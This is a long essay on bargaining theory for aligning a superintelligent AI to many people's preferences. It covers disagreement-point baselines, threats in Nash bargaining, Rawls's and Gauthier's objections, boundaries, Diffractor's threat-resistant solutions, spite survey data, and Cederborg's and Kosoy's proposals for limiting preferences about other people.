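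Randall initially put the overall chance that people like Bob would rule out every improvement at 20 percent. If his three reasons for doubt were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8 percent. He warned that his numbers were neither stable nor precise, and the three reasons could easily fail together, because someone like Bob who is unchanged by reflection is also likely to see through clever workarounds.

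A lottery might also be acceptable to both men. Suppose that, compared with no AI, an AI that punishes Dave is worth 4 to Bob and −2 to Dave, and an AI that spares Dave is worth −2 to Bob and 4 to Dave. Each man would block one of the two AIs, but a coin toss between the AIs is worth 1 to each man. So the argument works only if Bob and Dave also reject any chance of getting their way that the AI could offer. They don't have to if the filter checks each outcome separately, as davidad's must, because the filter then removes the coin toss.

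### Starting from an AI that does nothing

Randall changed his mind when he saw that davidad's baseline was a world without a superintelligence. The ruler Bob fears doesn't exist in that world, so once someone has built the AI, Bob is below his baseline even if the AI makes only a single cake or never acts. Randall concluded that Cederborg was entirely right about this baseline, and that the AI would do nothing, which would still leave Bob dissatisfied.

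He proposed setting the baseline at what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Bob could then no longer object to the AI's existence, since it exists in the baseline too. He would also have to consider what would follow if the AI stayed idle, because its makers or somebody else would probably try again. The permitted set could never be empty, because doing nothing gives everyone exactly their baseline.

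Cederborg answered with a second holdout, who agrees with Bob about everything except idle AIs. In his view, an AI that never acts isn't a person, so it can't be a bad ruler. He thinks the Dark Future begins when the AI does something, so he blocks everything except inaction. Randall found him less convincing than Bob and thought the new baseline had made the problem less urgent. The second holdout's veto depends on a forecast of what would happen if the AI did nothing. If somebody else's AI would take over, and he would consider that AI unethical too, his baseline already contains a Dark Future and he has much less reason to block an alternative.

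Cederborg has another example in which nobody is hostile and the forecast doesn't help. Builders in New Kingdom Egypt used stones from a ruined Middle Kingdom temple to build their own, which later fell into ruin as well. Intef believes that anyone with the power to do so must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Most people would be happy with either. But each man would rather see the stones destroyed by accident than have an AI fail to restore the temple he favours. Suppose that if this AI does nothing, somebody will release another AI that destroys the stones and kills everyone, which both men would regard as an accident. Each then blocks every plan except the one he favours. Ignoring hostile preferences would not remove this conflict, and if the AI let both men block plans, everyone would die.

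Even a terrible baseline doesn't guarantee room for improvement. Cederborg imagines one in which the AI makes everybody feel as if they were on fire for as long as possible. Gregg and Jeff would still block any relief, because one of them would consider whoever got it a heretic. Cederborg doesn't think anyone would build such an AI, but he uses the example to show that lowering the baseline helps only when people agree about which changes from it are good.

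### How common is spite?

Later in the exchange, Randall came to think it very likely that no improvement exists for a population of billions. He cited survey results in which more than 16 percent of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and more than 20 percent agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two.

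Both figures come from *What is malevolence*, an article on cruel and selfish personality traits, which took them from a dataset that Moshagen and colleagues published in 2024. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered a 16-item questionnaire. For the statement about hell, 6.4 percent strongly agreed and 10.3 percent agreed. For the one about punches, 7.7 percent strongly agreed and 13.4 percent agreed. These percentages are not adjusted to make the respondents representative of their countries.

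The punch statement is older and comes from a questionnaire that Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues gave to 946 students and 297 other adults for *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (2014). GBH's *Why Are We Spiteful Even Though It Bites Us Back* (2014) quotes it. The researchers defined spite as harming someone in a way that also leaves oneself worse off, which distinguishes it from ordinary aggression or greed. Every statement on their scale involves some disadvantage of this kind.

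This evidence is useful because the loss someone will accept puts a lower limit on w, the weight they place on another person's loss relative to their own. The table assumes that each punch, dollar or stay in hell matters the same amount to anyone who receives it.

| Choice | Share of people | What it implies about w |
|---|---|---|
| Take one punch so that a disliked person takes two | 21 percent agreed | at least 1/2 |
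| Give up $1 so that another player loses $18 | over a third did so in one condition | at least 1/18 |
| Go to hell so that some other people go too | 17 percent agreed | at least 1 divided by the number of other people |

The second row comes from a bargaining experiment that Marcus and colleagues describe. Participants could accept $2 out of $20 or reject the offer, in which case they got $1 and the other player got nothing. Many rejected it when they knew how unequal the split was and believed the other player knew about their $1 fallback.

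None of these choices amounts to refusing every offer. With a w of 1/2, the fanatic in Randall's example would get eight cakes and each heretic 1.3. But hostility at this level could block every improvement if enough people felt it towards one another. Suppose three people each lose half a cake's worth of utility for every cake either of the others gets. However the cakes are divided, their gains and losses add up to zero, so nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. This gives some support to Randall's later view if people who would like to hurt someone also resent that person's good fortune, which the survey didn't ask about.

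The answers may not reveal what people would do. *What is malevolence* says that perhaps 4 percent of respondents were insincere, although it expects more people to hide such feelings than to invent them. One of its readers wondered how many would really choose hell if somebody offered it, and suspected that those who agreed hadn't considered how long eternity is. Experiments provide some evidence about behaviour. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, participants had repeated chances to harm strangers secretly without giving anything up, and most were either consistently spiteful or consistently not. Marcus and colleagues put the consistently spiteful group at roughly 25 percent. Because the harm required no sacrifice, the experiment doesn't show what these people would have given up to inflict it.

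It is also unclear how much spite would remain after extrapolation. Among the 297 adults, older people tended to report less spite, with a correlation of −0.27. That fits the hope that people become less spiteful as they learn more, but comparing people of different ages can't show that any of them changed.

### If nothing is permitted

A designer who gives everyone a baseline needs to decide in advance what the AI should do if no option meets every baseline. Randall said it should fail gracefully, without turning into an AI that tortures people. Doing nothing is the obvious way to achieve this, and little is lost if the AI has only limited tasks, as in davidad's proposal.

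The problem is more serious if the AI is supposed to protect the world from other AIs. Cederborg asked what would have happened if someone had built a gatekeeper AI on definitions under which no Pareto improvement exists. If the gatekeeper stays idle, the next developer can do as they please, so Bob and Dave's disagreement has in effect given that developer control. If it holds back every other AI until it finds a plan that nobody blocks, it may hold them back forever.

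The AI could instead choose the option that comes closest to satisfying everyone, but this can be dangerous. Suppose a thousand people share Bob's views and Dave is the only heretic. If the AI minimizes the number of people below their baselines, it punishes Dave, because punishing him leaves one person below their baseline and sparing him leaves a thousand. The AI could instead minimize the largest shortfall on some common scale. It would still punish Dave if sparing him left Bob 1,000 below his baseline and punishing him left Dave only 100 below his. Dave was safe only because his veto was absolute, and a relaxed rule removes that protection. Cederborg expects such rules to favour the same people who dominate parliamentary CEV.

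Stopping altogether at least keeps Dave safe from this AI. The AI would be more useful if it also reported which baselines conflict, since its designers may not know that Bob and Dave exist. They could then decide, while they can still change the design, whether Bob should have a baseline, or whether his views about Dave should count towards it.

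## Entitlements and boundaries as the baseline

Bob and Dave get their vetoes from a forecast of their lives without a superintelligence. That forecast includes whatever people could get for themselves, even by force. A designer could instead set each party's baseline at what they are owed, so that nobody gains a veto by being dangerous. But then, before the bargaining starts, the designer needs a view about what people owe each other.

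### Threats that set the disagreement point

Nash's first paper on bargaining took the disagreement point as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe how his model works when the parties can also pay each other:

1. Each party declares a threat, meaning what it will do if the talks fail.
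2. The two threats together produce the disagreement point.
3. The parties do whatever makes their total payoff largest, and share the gain over the disagreement point equally.

In one of their examples, two people, here called Ana and Ben, have a joint project. If Ana does her part, Ben's best choice gives her 1 and him 5. She can also wreck the project, which leaves both of them with 0. Ana would never do this for its own sake because she would lose 1. But if she declares it as her threat, the disagreement point moves from (1, 5) to (0, 0), and an equal division of the total gives each of them 3, so Ben gives Ana 2 in return for not wrecking the project.

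If the largest total is S and the baselines are d₁ for Ana and d₂ for Ben, Ana ends up with

d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂) / 2 = S/2 + (d₁ − d₂) / 2

Only the difference between the baselines affects the result, so lowering Ben's baseline by 1 helps Ana as much as raising her own by 1. A threat that would hurt her by c and him by h if she carried it out is worth (h − c) / 2 to her, so she gains from making it whenever h is greater than c.

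| What Ana would do without a deal | Disagreement point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do her part | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Wreck the project, losing 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Wreck the project, losing 2 | (−1, 0) | (2.5, 3.5) |

The researcher who writes as Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that this gives everyone a reason to invent nastier threats. If you have an option you don't care about, and the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid it, you can demand $500. Kohlberg and Neyman apply their version of the theory to corruption and calculate what a public official's power to grant building permits is worth. If a designer used that figure as the official's baseline, the official would be entitled to the bribe.

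In real negotiations, threats have to be credible. If talks failed, Ana would rather do her part than lose 1, so Ben might ignore her threat. Nash's model avoids this problem by binding the parties to their threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) argues that enforcement is much less of a problem when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly. But repetition can also make the outcome harder to predict. *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (Houba and Wen, 2007) studies parties who can hurt each other between offers, as a union does when it strikes during wage talks. Such negotiations usually have many equilibria, some with costly delays, so a designer who wanted the baselines to reflect threats might have no single forecast to use.

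When an AI calculates the bargain, the designer makes Ana's threat binding by entering (0, 0) as the disagreement point. Ana doesn't have to bluff, and she never suffers the loss that carrying out the threat would cause her.

### Rawls's objection

In a 1955 book, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who disturb each other if they play at once. Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Luke has no equally good reply. Braithwaite concluded that a fair division would give Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17.

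Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that Matthew gets more evenings purely because noise bothers him less, and wrote that "to each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." If their preferences were reversed, the advantage would go to Luke. Rawls imagined Matthew as a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke as a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to drum whenever he liked.

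Rawls objected that nobody can explain fairness by taking people's preferences and relative positions as given, whatever they are, though he had no quarrel with game theory as mathematics or as an account of how amoral egoists might behave. He thought morality had to come in somewhere, and he brought it in through the procedure. People first agree on the principles by which they will judge complaints, knowing that the same principles will bind them in future circumstances they can't foresee, so nobody can tailor a principle to their own case. In his later work, the parties choose behind a veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that this veil deprives them of all knowledge of their personal characteristics. Luke and Matthew would then have to choose a rule for sharing evenings without knowing which of them plays the trumpet.

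Rawls later objected to much more than threats. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, cites a passage from *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* in which Rawls lists political power, wealth and native endowments alongside threat advantage, and denies that any of them is "the basis of political justice". By that standard, a rich person's current wealth is no better as a baseline than the threat advantage Matthew gets from his trumpet.

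The main argument for counting threats is that a party has no practical reason to keep an agreement if it could get more by fighting. For this reason, a commenter on Diffractor's post suggested that the disagreement point should reflect what would actually happen if bargaining broke down. This argument matters a great deal while governments are still deciding whether to share an AI, because any of them can walk out, but much less once a superintelligent AI is enforcing the agreement, because few parties could then do better by fighting. Counting their threats at that stage rewards them for power they no longer have.

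### Robbery, Gauthier's proviso and equal shares

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan accepted a starting point that included force. He imagined people without laws who divide their effort between producing things, stealing from others and guarding what they have. Eventually they settle into what he called the natural distribution. They then agree to disarm because this saves everyone the effort of fighting. Buchanan didn't claim that the natural distribution was just, and he recognized that if some people were much stronger than others, the agreement might resemble a contract of slavery.

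David Gauthier, a philosopher who wanted to derive morality from rational agreement, rejected this starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He required the parties' initial positions to satisfy a proviso that nobody may better their own position by worsening someone else's, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. You worsen someone's position if you leave them worse off than they would have been in your absence. Pushing someone into a river therefore worsens their position, but failing to rescue someone who fell in does not, because they would have drowned without you too.

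To compare these starting points, suppose Ana and Ben are farmers. Working alone, Ana grows 12 units of food and Ben grows 8. Ana is stronger, and by spending 2 units on weapons she can take 6 of Ben's, which leaves her with 16 and him with 2. If they worked together, they would produce 30. The table includes two further baselines, and in every row Ana and Ben share the gain over the baseline equally.

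| How the designer sets the baselines | Baselines (Ana, Ben) | Result (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| What each has when Ana robs Ben (Buchanan) | 16, 2 | 22, 8 |
| What each can secure whatever the other does | 12, 2 | 20, 10 |
| What each has without robbery (Gauthier) | 12, 8 | 17, 13 |
| An equal share of what they grow separately | 10, 10 | 15, 15 |

With Buchanan's starting point, Ana can block an equal division of the 30, because 15 is less than she gets by robbery. Ben ends up with 8, which is what he would have had if he had never met her, so his only gain from the agreement is that the robbery stops. With Gauthier's starting point, Ben can block any division that gives him less than his own harvest, and Ana can no longer block the equal division.

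Gauthier supported the proviso with a story about masters and slaves. The masters notice that coercion is expensive, and offer to free the slaves if they will keep serving voluntarily. Both sides would be better off. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving, because they agreed only to escape the coercion. Gauthier concluded that people will willingly comply with an agreement only if it doesn't start from coercion. This argument works for a society that depends on its members' cooperation, but it is weaker if an AI can enforce the agreement without that cooperation. A designer who adopts the proviso for such an AI therefore needs to believe that coercion is wrong, not just that it is inefficient.

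The proviso also relies on the moral judgments that people are entitled to use their own abilities and keep what they produce, and that harming someone is different from failing to help. Someone who can produce very little gets a very low baseline (as in other theories based on mutual advantage, which may leave such people out altogether). A baseline can also include the proceeds of past violations, as Ana's 12 does if her grandfather stole half her land from Ben's grandfather. To apply the proviso to all of humanity, a designer would have to estimate what everyone would have today without centuries of conquest and slavery, or decide how long ago an injustice must have happened before the AI may ignore it.

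Equal shares avoid the historical question by ignoring who produced what. Rawls measured mutual advantage from an equal division. Otsuka explains that Rawls contrasted this with measuring it from people's present positions in a society where luck has made property very unequal. With an equal division as the baseline, anyone can block an outcome that leaves them with less than an equal share. But Ana may object that the designer has taken 2 units of her harvest and given them to Ben, which Gauthier's proviso forbids.

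An equal baseline can also permit a great deal of inequality. In Rawls's discussion, strict equality makes everybody poor because taxes remove the reward for training or working harder. Suppose everyone has an income of 10 under strict equality. One alternative tax system gives each member of the less advantaged group 20 and each member of the more advantaged group 30, while another gives them 18 and 45. Both alternatives give everyone more than 10, so neither group blocks either one. If utility equals income, the Nash solution selects the second alternative and the egalitarian solution selects the first.

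Rawls preferred the arrangement that is best for the less advantaged. Part of his argument was that society could move away from equality as long as everyone gained, and stop when further moves would help one group only by hurting the other. Otsuka objects that this result depends on the route. If society first moves to (20, 30) and treats that as the new baseline, the less advantaged can block (18, 45). If it goes straight to (18, 45), the more advantaged can block (20, 30). If an AI updated the baselines after each decision, the option it considered first would determine which group got a veto. A designer can prevent this by keeping the original baseline, but then needs some other principle to choose between the two alternatives.

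The designer must also decide what to divide into shares. Equal shares of money, land or computing power give people unequal utilities, because some people need more than others or want things that money can't buy. The value of a share also depends on what other people are allowed to do with theirs. A billionth of the world's computing power isn't worth much to you if the owner of another billionth is allowed to use it to attack you.

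A designer who wants to avoid moral judgments could instead use each party's security level, which Kohlberg and Neyman define as the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Each party could then block only outcomes worse than its security level. Ben's is 2 because he can't stop the robbery. Ana's is 12, which she gets by staying at home, because if she armed herself and Ben left his field bare, she would have wasted the 2 she spent on weapons. This approach requires no theory of rights, but threats still affect the baseline. Ben's level assumes that Ana attacks him, whereas hers assumes that she stays at home, so the baseline counts the harm she could do to him but not what she would spend on weapons. In the example of the joint project, the security levels are 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and sharing the gain equally gives her 3.5, even more than the 3 she gets under Nash's model.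 Her share also stays at 3.5 when she would lose more by wrecking the project. In a world of billions, a person's security level is what they could keep if everybody else combined against them, which for most people is almost nothing.

### Boundaries between people

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, proposes looking for the disagreement point in the boundaries that already separate living things from their surroundings. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. Critch argues that such boundaries exist in the world and aren't just a matter of opinion, so they could supply the natural starting point that bargaining theory lacks.

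Bargaining theory generally treats your fallback, which is what you have after walking away from a negotiation, as fixed, but other people can change it. For example, if someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, you may have them arrested instead of just going home. The fallback stays constant only if something protects it from what happens in the talks. Homes do this for many people. Norms such as minding your own business and not attacking others give everyone the same simple fallback, which is to go home and do their own thing.

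Critch suggests three questions for finding these fallbacks:

- Is there a physical boundary around each party, and is it strong enough to let the party withdraw behind it?
- If not, does a social convention protect the boundary?
- If not, would the parties have agreed to respect it behind a veil of ignorance?

With boundaries as the baseline, Ben's fence would protect his harvest, and he could block outcomes that are worse for him than being left alone behind it. The result would be much like Gauthier's. Ana's greater strength would give her no advantage, provided the designer treats the fence as protected even though she can climb it. But Critch's first question is about physical strength, and Ben's fence fails that test. His protection has to come from a convention or from the imagined agreement, which is Rawls's way of bringing in morality.

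Deciding which crossings count also takes moral judgment. One commenter on Critch's post observed that boundaries usually need holes to be useful. A cell that let nothing through would die, and people's boundaries need holes too. Smoke, noise, germs and advertising cross them all day. If every crossing counted, Luke could block Matthew's trumpet and Matthew could block Luke's piano, but neither could block the other's playing if only physical contact counted.

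Some boundaries also lie inside others. A border protects a country from its neighbours, but if the country's government holds the baseline, that baseline doesn't protect a dissident inside the country. Nor does the fence around a family's yard protect a child from its parents. Someone has to decide whether the person, the family or the state holds the baseline. Some boundaries also result from past threats. Critch notes that wars are largely about violating existing boundaries and deciding where the new ones will be, so a designer who uses today's borders is in part using the outcomes of old wars.

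Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that there may be a series of disagreement points. If two parties can't agree while respecting each other's outer boundaries, they move closer to conflict and bargain again with tighter, less comfortable boundaries. On this view, the parties can use a boundary to decide where to stop only if they also agree which boundary in the series matters.

### Whether the argument is circular

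Every alternative to threats therefore depends on a moral judgment that the bargaining didn't produce. A critic could say that this makes the method circular, because the designer settles all the important questions before any bargaining takes place. The designer decides what everyone is entitled to, sets the baselines accordingly, and then presents the result as something the parties would agree to.

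The farming example supports the critic. Ana and Ben share the gain equally, so all the inequality in each row of the table comes from the baselines. Gauthier's baseline allocates 20 of the 30 according to rights, leaving Ana and Ben to bargain over only the other 10.

People also disagree about rights. Ana may think she owns her harvest while Ben thinks the land belongs to everyone. They could bargain over which theory of rights to use, but that bargaining would need its own disagreement point. A commenter on Diffractor's post proposed repeating the process, with each round of bargaining setting the disagreement point for the round below it. He hoped the range of possible disagreement points would shrink each time, but recognized that the process might go on forever if no round settled on one answer.

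One reply is that perhaps bargaining should only divide what rights leave over. When someone dies, a court has to establish what they owned before the heirs can divide it. This isn't circular, because the heirs' agreement was never meant to show what the person owned. Similarly, a designer can have independent reasons for holding that Ana may not rob Ben, and then use bargaining for questions those reasons don't answer, such as how to divide the extra 10. The objection does more damage to anyone who claims that the bargain justifies the rights. Gauthier was aware of this and tried to show that rational people would accept the proviso before they bargained. If his argument fails, he has assumed part of the morality he set out to derive, whereas the designer has only made a moral assumption that others can examine.

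What is left to divide may also be worth far more than what people's rights guarantee them. If an AI raised the farmers' total from 30 to 3,000, Gauthier's baselines would leave Ana only 4 ahead of Ben, and they would have little reason to keep arguing about who owned the harvest. Threats would remain important, because a more powerful AI can do more harm as well as more good. If Ana could threaten Ben with a loss of 1,000 without losing anything herself, she would gain 500 however rich they both were. A rough theory of rights might therefore be good enough for dividing great wealth, as long as it rules out threats. It would still have to be right about matters that wealth can't compensate for, such as whether anyone may alter another person's mind.

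### Removing threats without a theory of rights

Diffractor tried to make bargaining less dependent on threats by changing the mathematics instead of adding rights. Diffractor started from the coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), a solution that Kalai and Kalai (2011) present in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*. It gives the same answer as Nash's model of threats when the parties can pay each other. Kalai and Kalai split every two-person game into a cooperative game, in which the players have identical payoffs, and a competitive game, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. They then add the best result of the cooperative game to the value of the competitive one.

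Their example has two hot-dog vendors who can each go to the beach, which has 200 customers, or the airport, which has 80. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other $1. If they go to the same place, they share the customers equally. Left to themselves, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. They would make $680 in total if the more profitable vendor went to the beach and the other to the airport. The coco value gives them $440 and $240, so the vendor at the beach makes $600 and pays the other $160.

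Kalai and Kalai prove that only this solution satisfies five axioms:

- The players' total is as large as possible.
- If one player does better than the other in every outcome, that player's value is larger.
- Adding a fixed sum to a player's payoffs adds the same sum to that player's value.
- A new strategy that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- Gaining a new strategy never lowers a player's value.

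Diffractor gives up the last one, that an extra option can't hurt you. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve, and you do well. If you can steer, your opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, and you do worse.

Without that axiom, the case for paying threateners fails. The proof begins with a player whose only option is to carry out their most effective threat. It is sensible to pay such a player, just as it's sensible to swerve for a car that can't swerve. The axiom then implies that the player must get at least as much after gaining other options. But Diffractor might pay someone who was unavoidably locked into doing harm and still refuse to pay someone who could choose not to.

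Diffractor's replacement uses a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point. This is a joint plan, possibly based on a shared random signal such as a coin toss, in which nobody could do better by abandoning their part while the others follow theirs. The parties then share equally the gain over the disagreement point. Ana would lose by wrecking the joint project, so the disagreement point there is (1, 5), and her threat gets her nothing. The vendors' result stays the same because going to the beach was already the best choice for each of them.

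Diffractor's method still allows the robbery, however. Ana profits from robbing Ben, and his best response is to go on farming, so the only equilibrium is (16, 2), the same result as Buchanan's. The method removes threats that people would regret carrying out, but Ben still needs a right to his harvest because the method doesn't stop aggression that benefits the aggressor or protect against people who sincerely want to do harm.

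Diffractor admits two other problems. Games often have many correlated equilibria, some more favourable to one side, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. It is also unclear how to extend the method beyond two parties, because what a group could achieve alone depends on whether everyone else unites against it, splits into rival teams or acts individually. With eight billion parties, there are very many possibilities.

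Some readers objected to the basic idea. One argued that if people can choose their whole policy in advance, they may benefit from committing to carry out a threat, even though they would regret it when the moment came. For example, a driver who can swerve can decide beforehand never to do so. The same reader noted that the method gives people a reason to change their preferences before bargaining starts. If Ana came to enjoy wrecking projects, her threat would become an equilibrium and Ben would have to pay. The reader didn't think this was a very strong objection, since the original method doesn't reward honesty about preferences either.

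The equal division of gains also assumes that utility rises roughly in proportion to money. In the discussion of Critch's post, Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that this would be true in the most important negotiations, such as those among superintelligences over how to use the universe's resources.

Another of Diffractor's readers thought it would be better to identify unnecessary axioms before having a motive to drop any. Diffractor looked for an axiom to reject after seeing that the five together reward threats. That is a reasonable way to find a mistaken assumption, but it means Diffractor first judged that threats shouldn't be rewarded and then chose the mathematics to fit that judgment.

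## Limiting which preferences can block an outcome

A theory of entitlements can stop Ana from gaining a veto by threatening Ben, but it doesn't stop Bob, who threatens nobody and sincerely believes that a superintelligence must punish Dave. Bob blocks every AI that spares Dave because his baseline covers everything he cares about, including what happens to Dave. Several proposals would let people like Bob keep a baseline but limit what they can use it to block.

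### A say over preferences about oneself

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests a rule for modifying parliamentary CEV. If a preference is about some person, say Steve, the AI takes it into account only if

- it counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule covers everyone else in the bargain. Fanatics' delegates would then have no reason to vote for the maximum punishment, so heretics' delegates would have no reason to agree to a lesser one to prevent it. In Yudkowsky's example of the hostile 1 percent, the rule raises an ordinary person's baseline from −0.01 to 0.99. davidad's filter does the same but, unlike Cederborg's rule, requires a forecast of the world without a superintelligence.

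The rule requires a way to classify preferences. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of its terms would protect the heretics. He is surely right about torture, although an inquisitor might sincerely believe that burning a heretic saves the heretic's soul. Milder paternalism is harder to exclude. If eight billion people want Steve to give up drinking to protect his liver, their wishes count as concern for his well-being, whatever Steve thinks of them.

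Bob's objection is also hard to classify. He doesn't want an AI that neglects its duty to rule the world, and one could call this a preference about the AI. Cederborg would give Dave a say over this preference because it includes a demand about what the AI does to Dave. A designer who read "about Dave" more narrowly would let Bob keep his veto.

### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg calls the wider feature he wants Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI). A design has SPADI if it gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences the AI adopts about them. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that Steve needs this influence because a clever AI that wanted to hurt him would find ways around any constraints its designers had added, so the safest time to protect him is before the AI acquires any goals concerning him. Cederborg considers SPADI necessary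 for safety but far from sufficient.

Cederborg illustrates this with Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes doing so. Everyone else would prefer him to stop liking it, and they all agree about everything else. The AI can change Dave without side effects. Nobody thinks this would violate his rights or has views about personal autonomy, and everyone agrees that they all feel equally strongly. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while an AI with SPADI will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no design can both have SPADI and count as doing what a group wants.

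The example proves that the two aims can conflict, but it gives little evidence of how often they do, because it excludes the attachment to autonomy that many people have. It also doesn't establish that SPADI is necessary, because Steve might have good reason to trust an AI that took its goals from people who wish him well, even if he had no special influence over its goals for him. Cederborg answers that a rule for combining billions of people's wishes can produce goals that hardly any of them share, as parliamentary CEV does.

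An ordinary baseline wouldn't fully protect Dave either. Suppose cracking his knuckles is worth 1 to him, and the AI removes the habit but gives him something else worth 5. His utility rises by 4, so he is above his baseline and can't block the change. With SPADI, he would have to agree to the exchange.

### Sen's conflict between liberty and unanimity

Cederborg pointed Randall to an older result about preferences of this kind. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of Prude having to read it. The utilities below are made up to match these rankings.

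| Who reads the book | Prude's utility | Lewd's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 0 |
| Prude | 1 | 2 |
| Lewd | 0 | 1 |

If each man decides about his own reading, Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it. But both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd. Sen proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences while giving at least two people the final say over one private choice each and following every unanimous preference.

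Cederborg's rule favours private choice. Prude wants Lewd not to read the book, and Lewd wants Prude to read it. The AI ignores each preference unless the man it is about approves, so Lewd gets the book, and each man has 1 less than he could have had. They could avoid this loss if each approved of the other's preference on condition that the other did the same. Cederborg states the rule briefly and doesn't specify whether approval can be conditional. If it can, people can trade away their protection when they both want to, but they may also come under pressure to do so.

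Sen suspected that liberty depends less on rules for combining preferences than on people learning to respect one another's choices. Anyone who hopes that extrapolation will make people more tolerant is relying on a similar change in attitudes.

### Kosoy's two rounds of bargaining

Kosoy's solution is to ignore preferences about other people at first and bring them back later. She starts by separating what a person's utility can depend on into three parts: the person's own experiences, xᵢ, the experiences of all the other users, x₋ᵢ, and everything else, y, which nobody can observe directly. She then replaces each utility function uᵢ with an altered one:

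(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible x′

The altered function rates each outcome as if everyone else's experiences were arranged exactly as person i would like. She calls D the denosing operator, because economists call preferences about other people's lives "nosy". The procedure is then:

1. Bargain with the altered utilities, with everyone's death as the disagreement point.
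2. Work out how good the result is for each person according to their true utilities.
3. Bargain again with the true utilities, using those figures as the new disagreement point.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben each get 0 from death, 1 from a quiet life and 2 from a loud one. Ben also loses 3 if Ana is loud, even though she lives too far away for him to hear her. (If he could hear her, the noise would be part of his own experiences, and the operator would leave his objection alone.)

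| Outcome | True utilities (Ana, Ben) | Altered utilities (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Both loud | 2, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Ana loud, Ben quiet | 2, −2 | 2, 1 |
| Ana quiet, Ben loud | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Both quiet | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Both dead | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ana's and Ben's altered utilities are highest when both people are loud, so that is the result of the first round. Ben's baseline is now −1 by his true utilities, and Ana's is 2. In the second round, she can block any outcome that makes her quiet, so Ben stays at −1.

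By his own values, Ben would have been better off if everyone had died. A single round of Nash bargaining from death would have made Ana quiet, giving her a utility of 1 and Ben a utility of 2. Kosoy's earlier proposal guaranteed people an outcome no worse than death by their own values, but the two-round version guarantees this only by their altered values.

Ben does somewhat better if he can compensate Ana, for instance by giving her something they value equally. The Nash solution in the second round then has him give her 2 in exchange for being quiet. She ends up with 3 and he ends up with 0, which is exactly as good for him as death. In a single round, each would have got 1.5.

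Kosoy accepts this loss because she doesn't want other people's disapproval to control anyone's private life. Her example is a majority that is disgusted by gay sex and would prefer it not to happen anywhere. She would rather tolerate things she disapproves of far away than give people that power over her. She also expects cases like Ben's to be rare, because she thinks most people care little about what happens far away from them and sometimes pretend to care more than they do.

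Kosoy's first round greatly helps a person whom many others want to mistreat. If a million people would mildly enjoy seeing a celebrity suffer, a single round of Nash bargaining leaves the celebrity barely better off than dead. In Kosoy's first round, each of the million rates outcomes as if the celebrity were already suffering, so leaving the celebrity alone doesn't lower any of their ratings. The celebrity then enters the second round with a utility of 100 and can block any mistreatment that isn't fully compensated.

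Prude and Lewd also benefit. The first round gives Lewd the book, which sets the baselines at 0 for Prude and 1 for Lewd. In the second round, both gain if Prude reads it instead. Kosoy thus treats private choices as property that people can exchange, so neither man's liberty prevents a deal they both want.

The second round always permits at least one outcome, because the result of the first round gives everyone exactly their new baseline. Someone who thinks any inhabited world is worse than extinction can no longer block every inhabited world, since their own baseline is now an inhabited world. Kosoy therefore thought there would be much less need to exclude people with extreme values.

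### Copies inside an experience

Another participant in the discussion found a gap in the operator. Suppose Ana wants to experience Ben's suffering in every detail. An experience that detailed might amount to a simulation of Ben, in which case a copy of him would suffer as part of Ana's own experiences. The operator changes only how Ana rates other people's experiences, so it doesn't remove her wish.

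If Ana may choose her own experiences freely, the first round creates the suffering copy, and the second round starts from a world that contains it. Ben may be horrified, but he can't stop this unless he has something to offer her. The AI could instead treat the copy as a user with wishes of its own, but then someone who wanted to experience Hitler's suffering might have to experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

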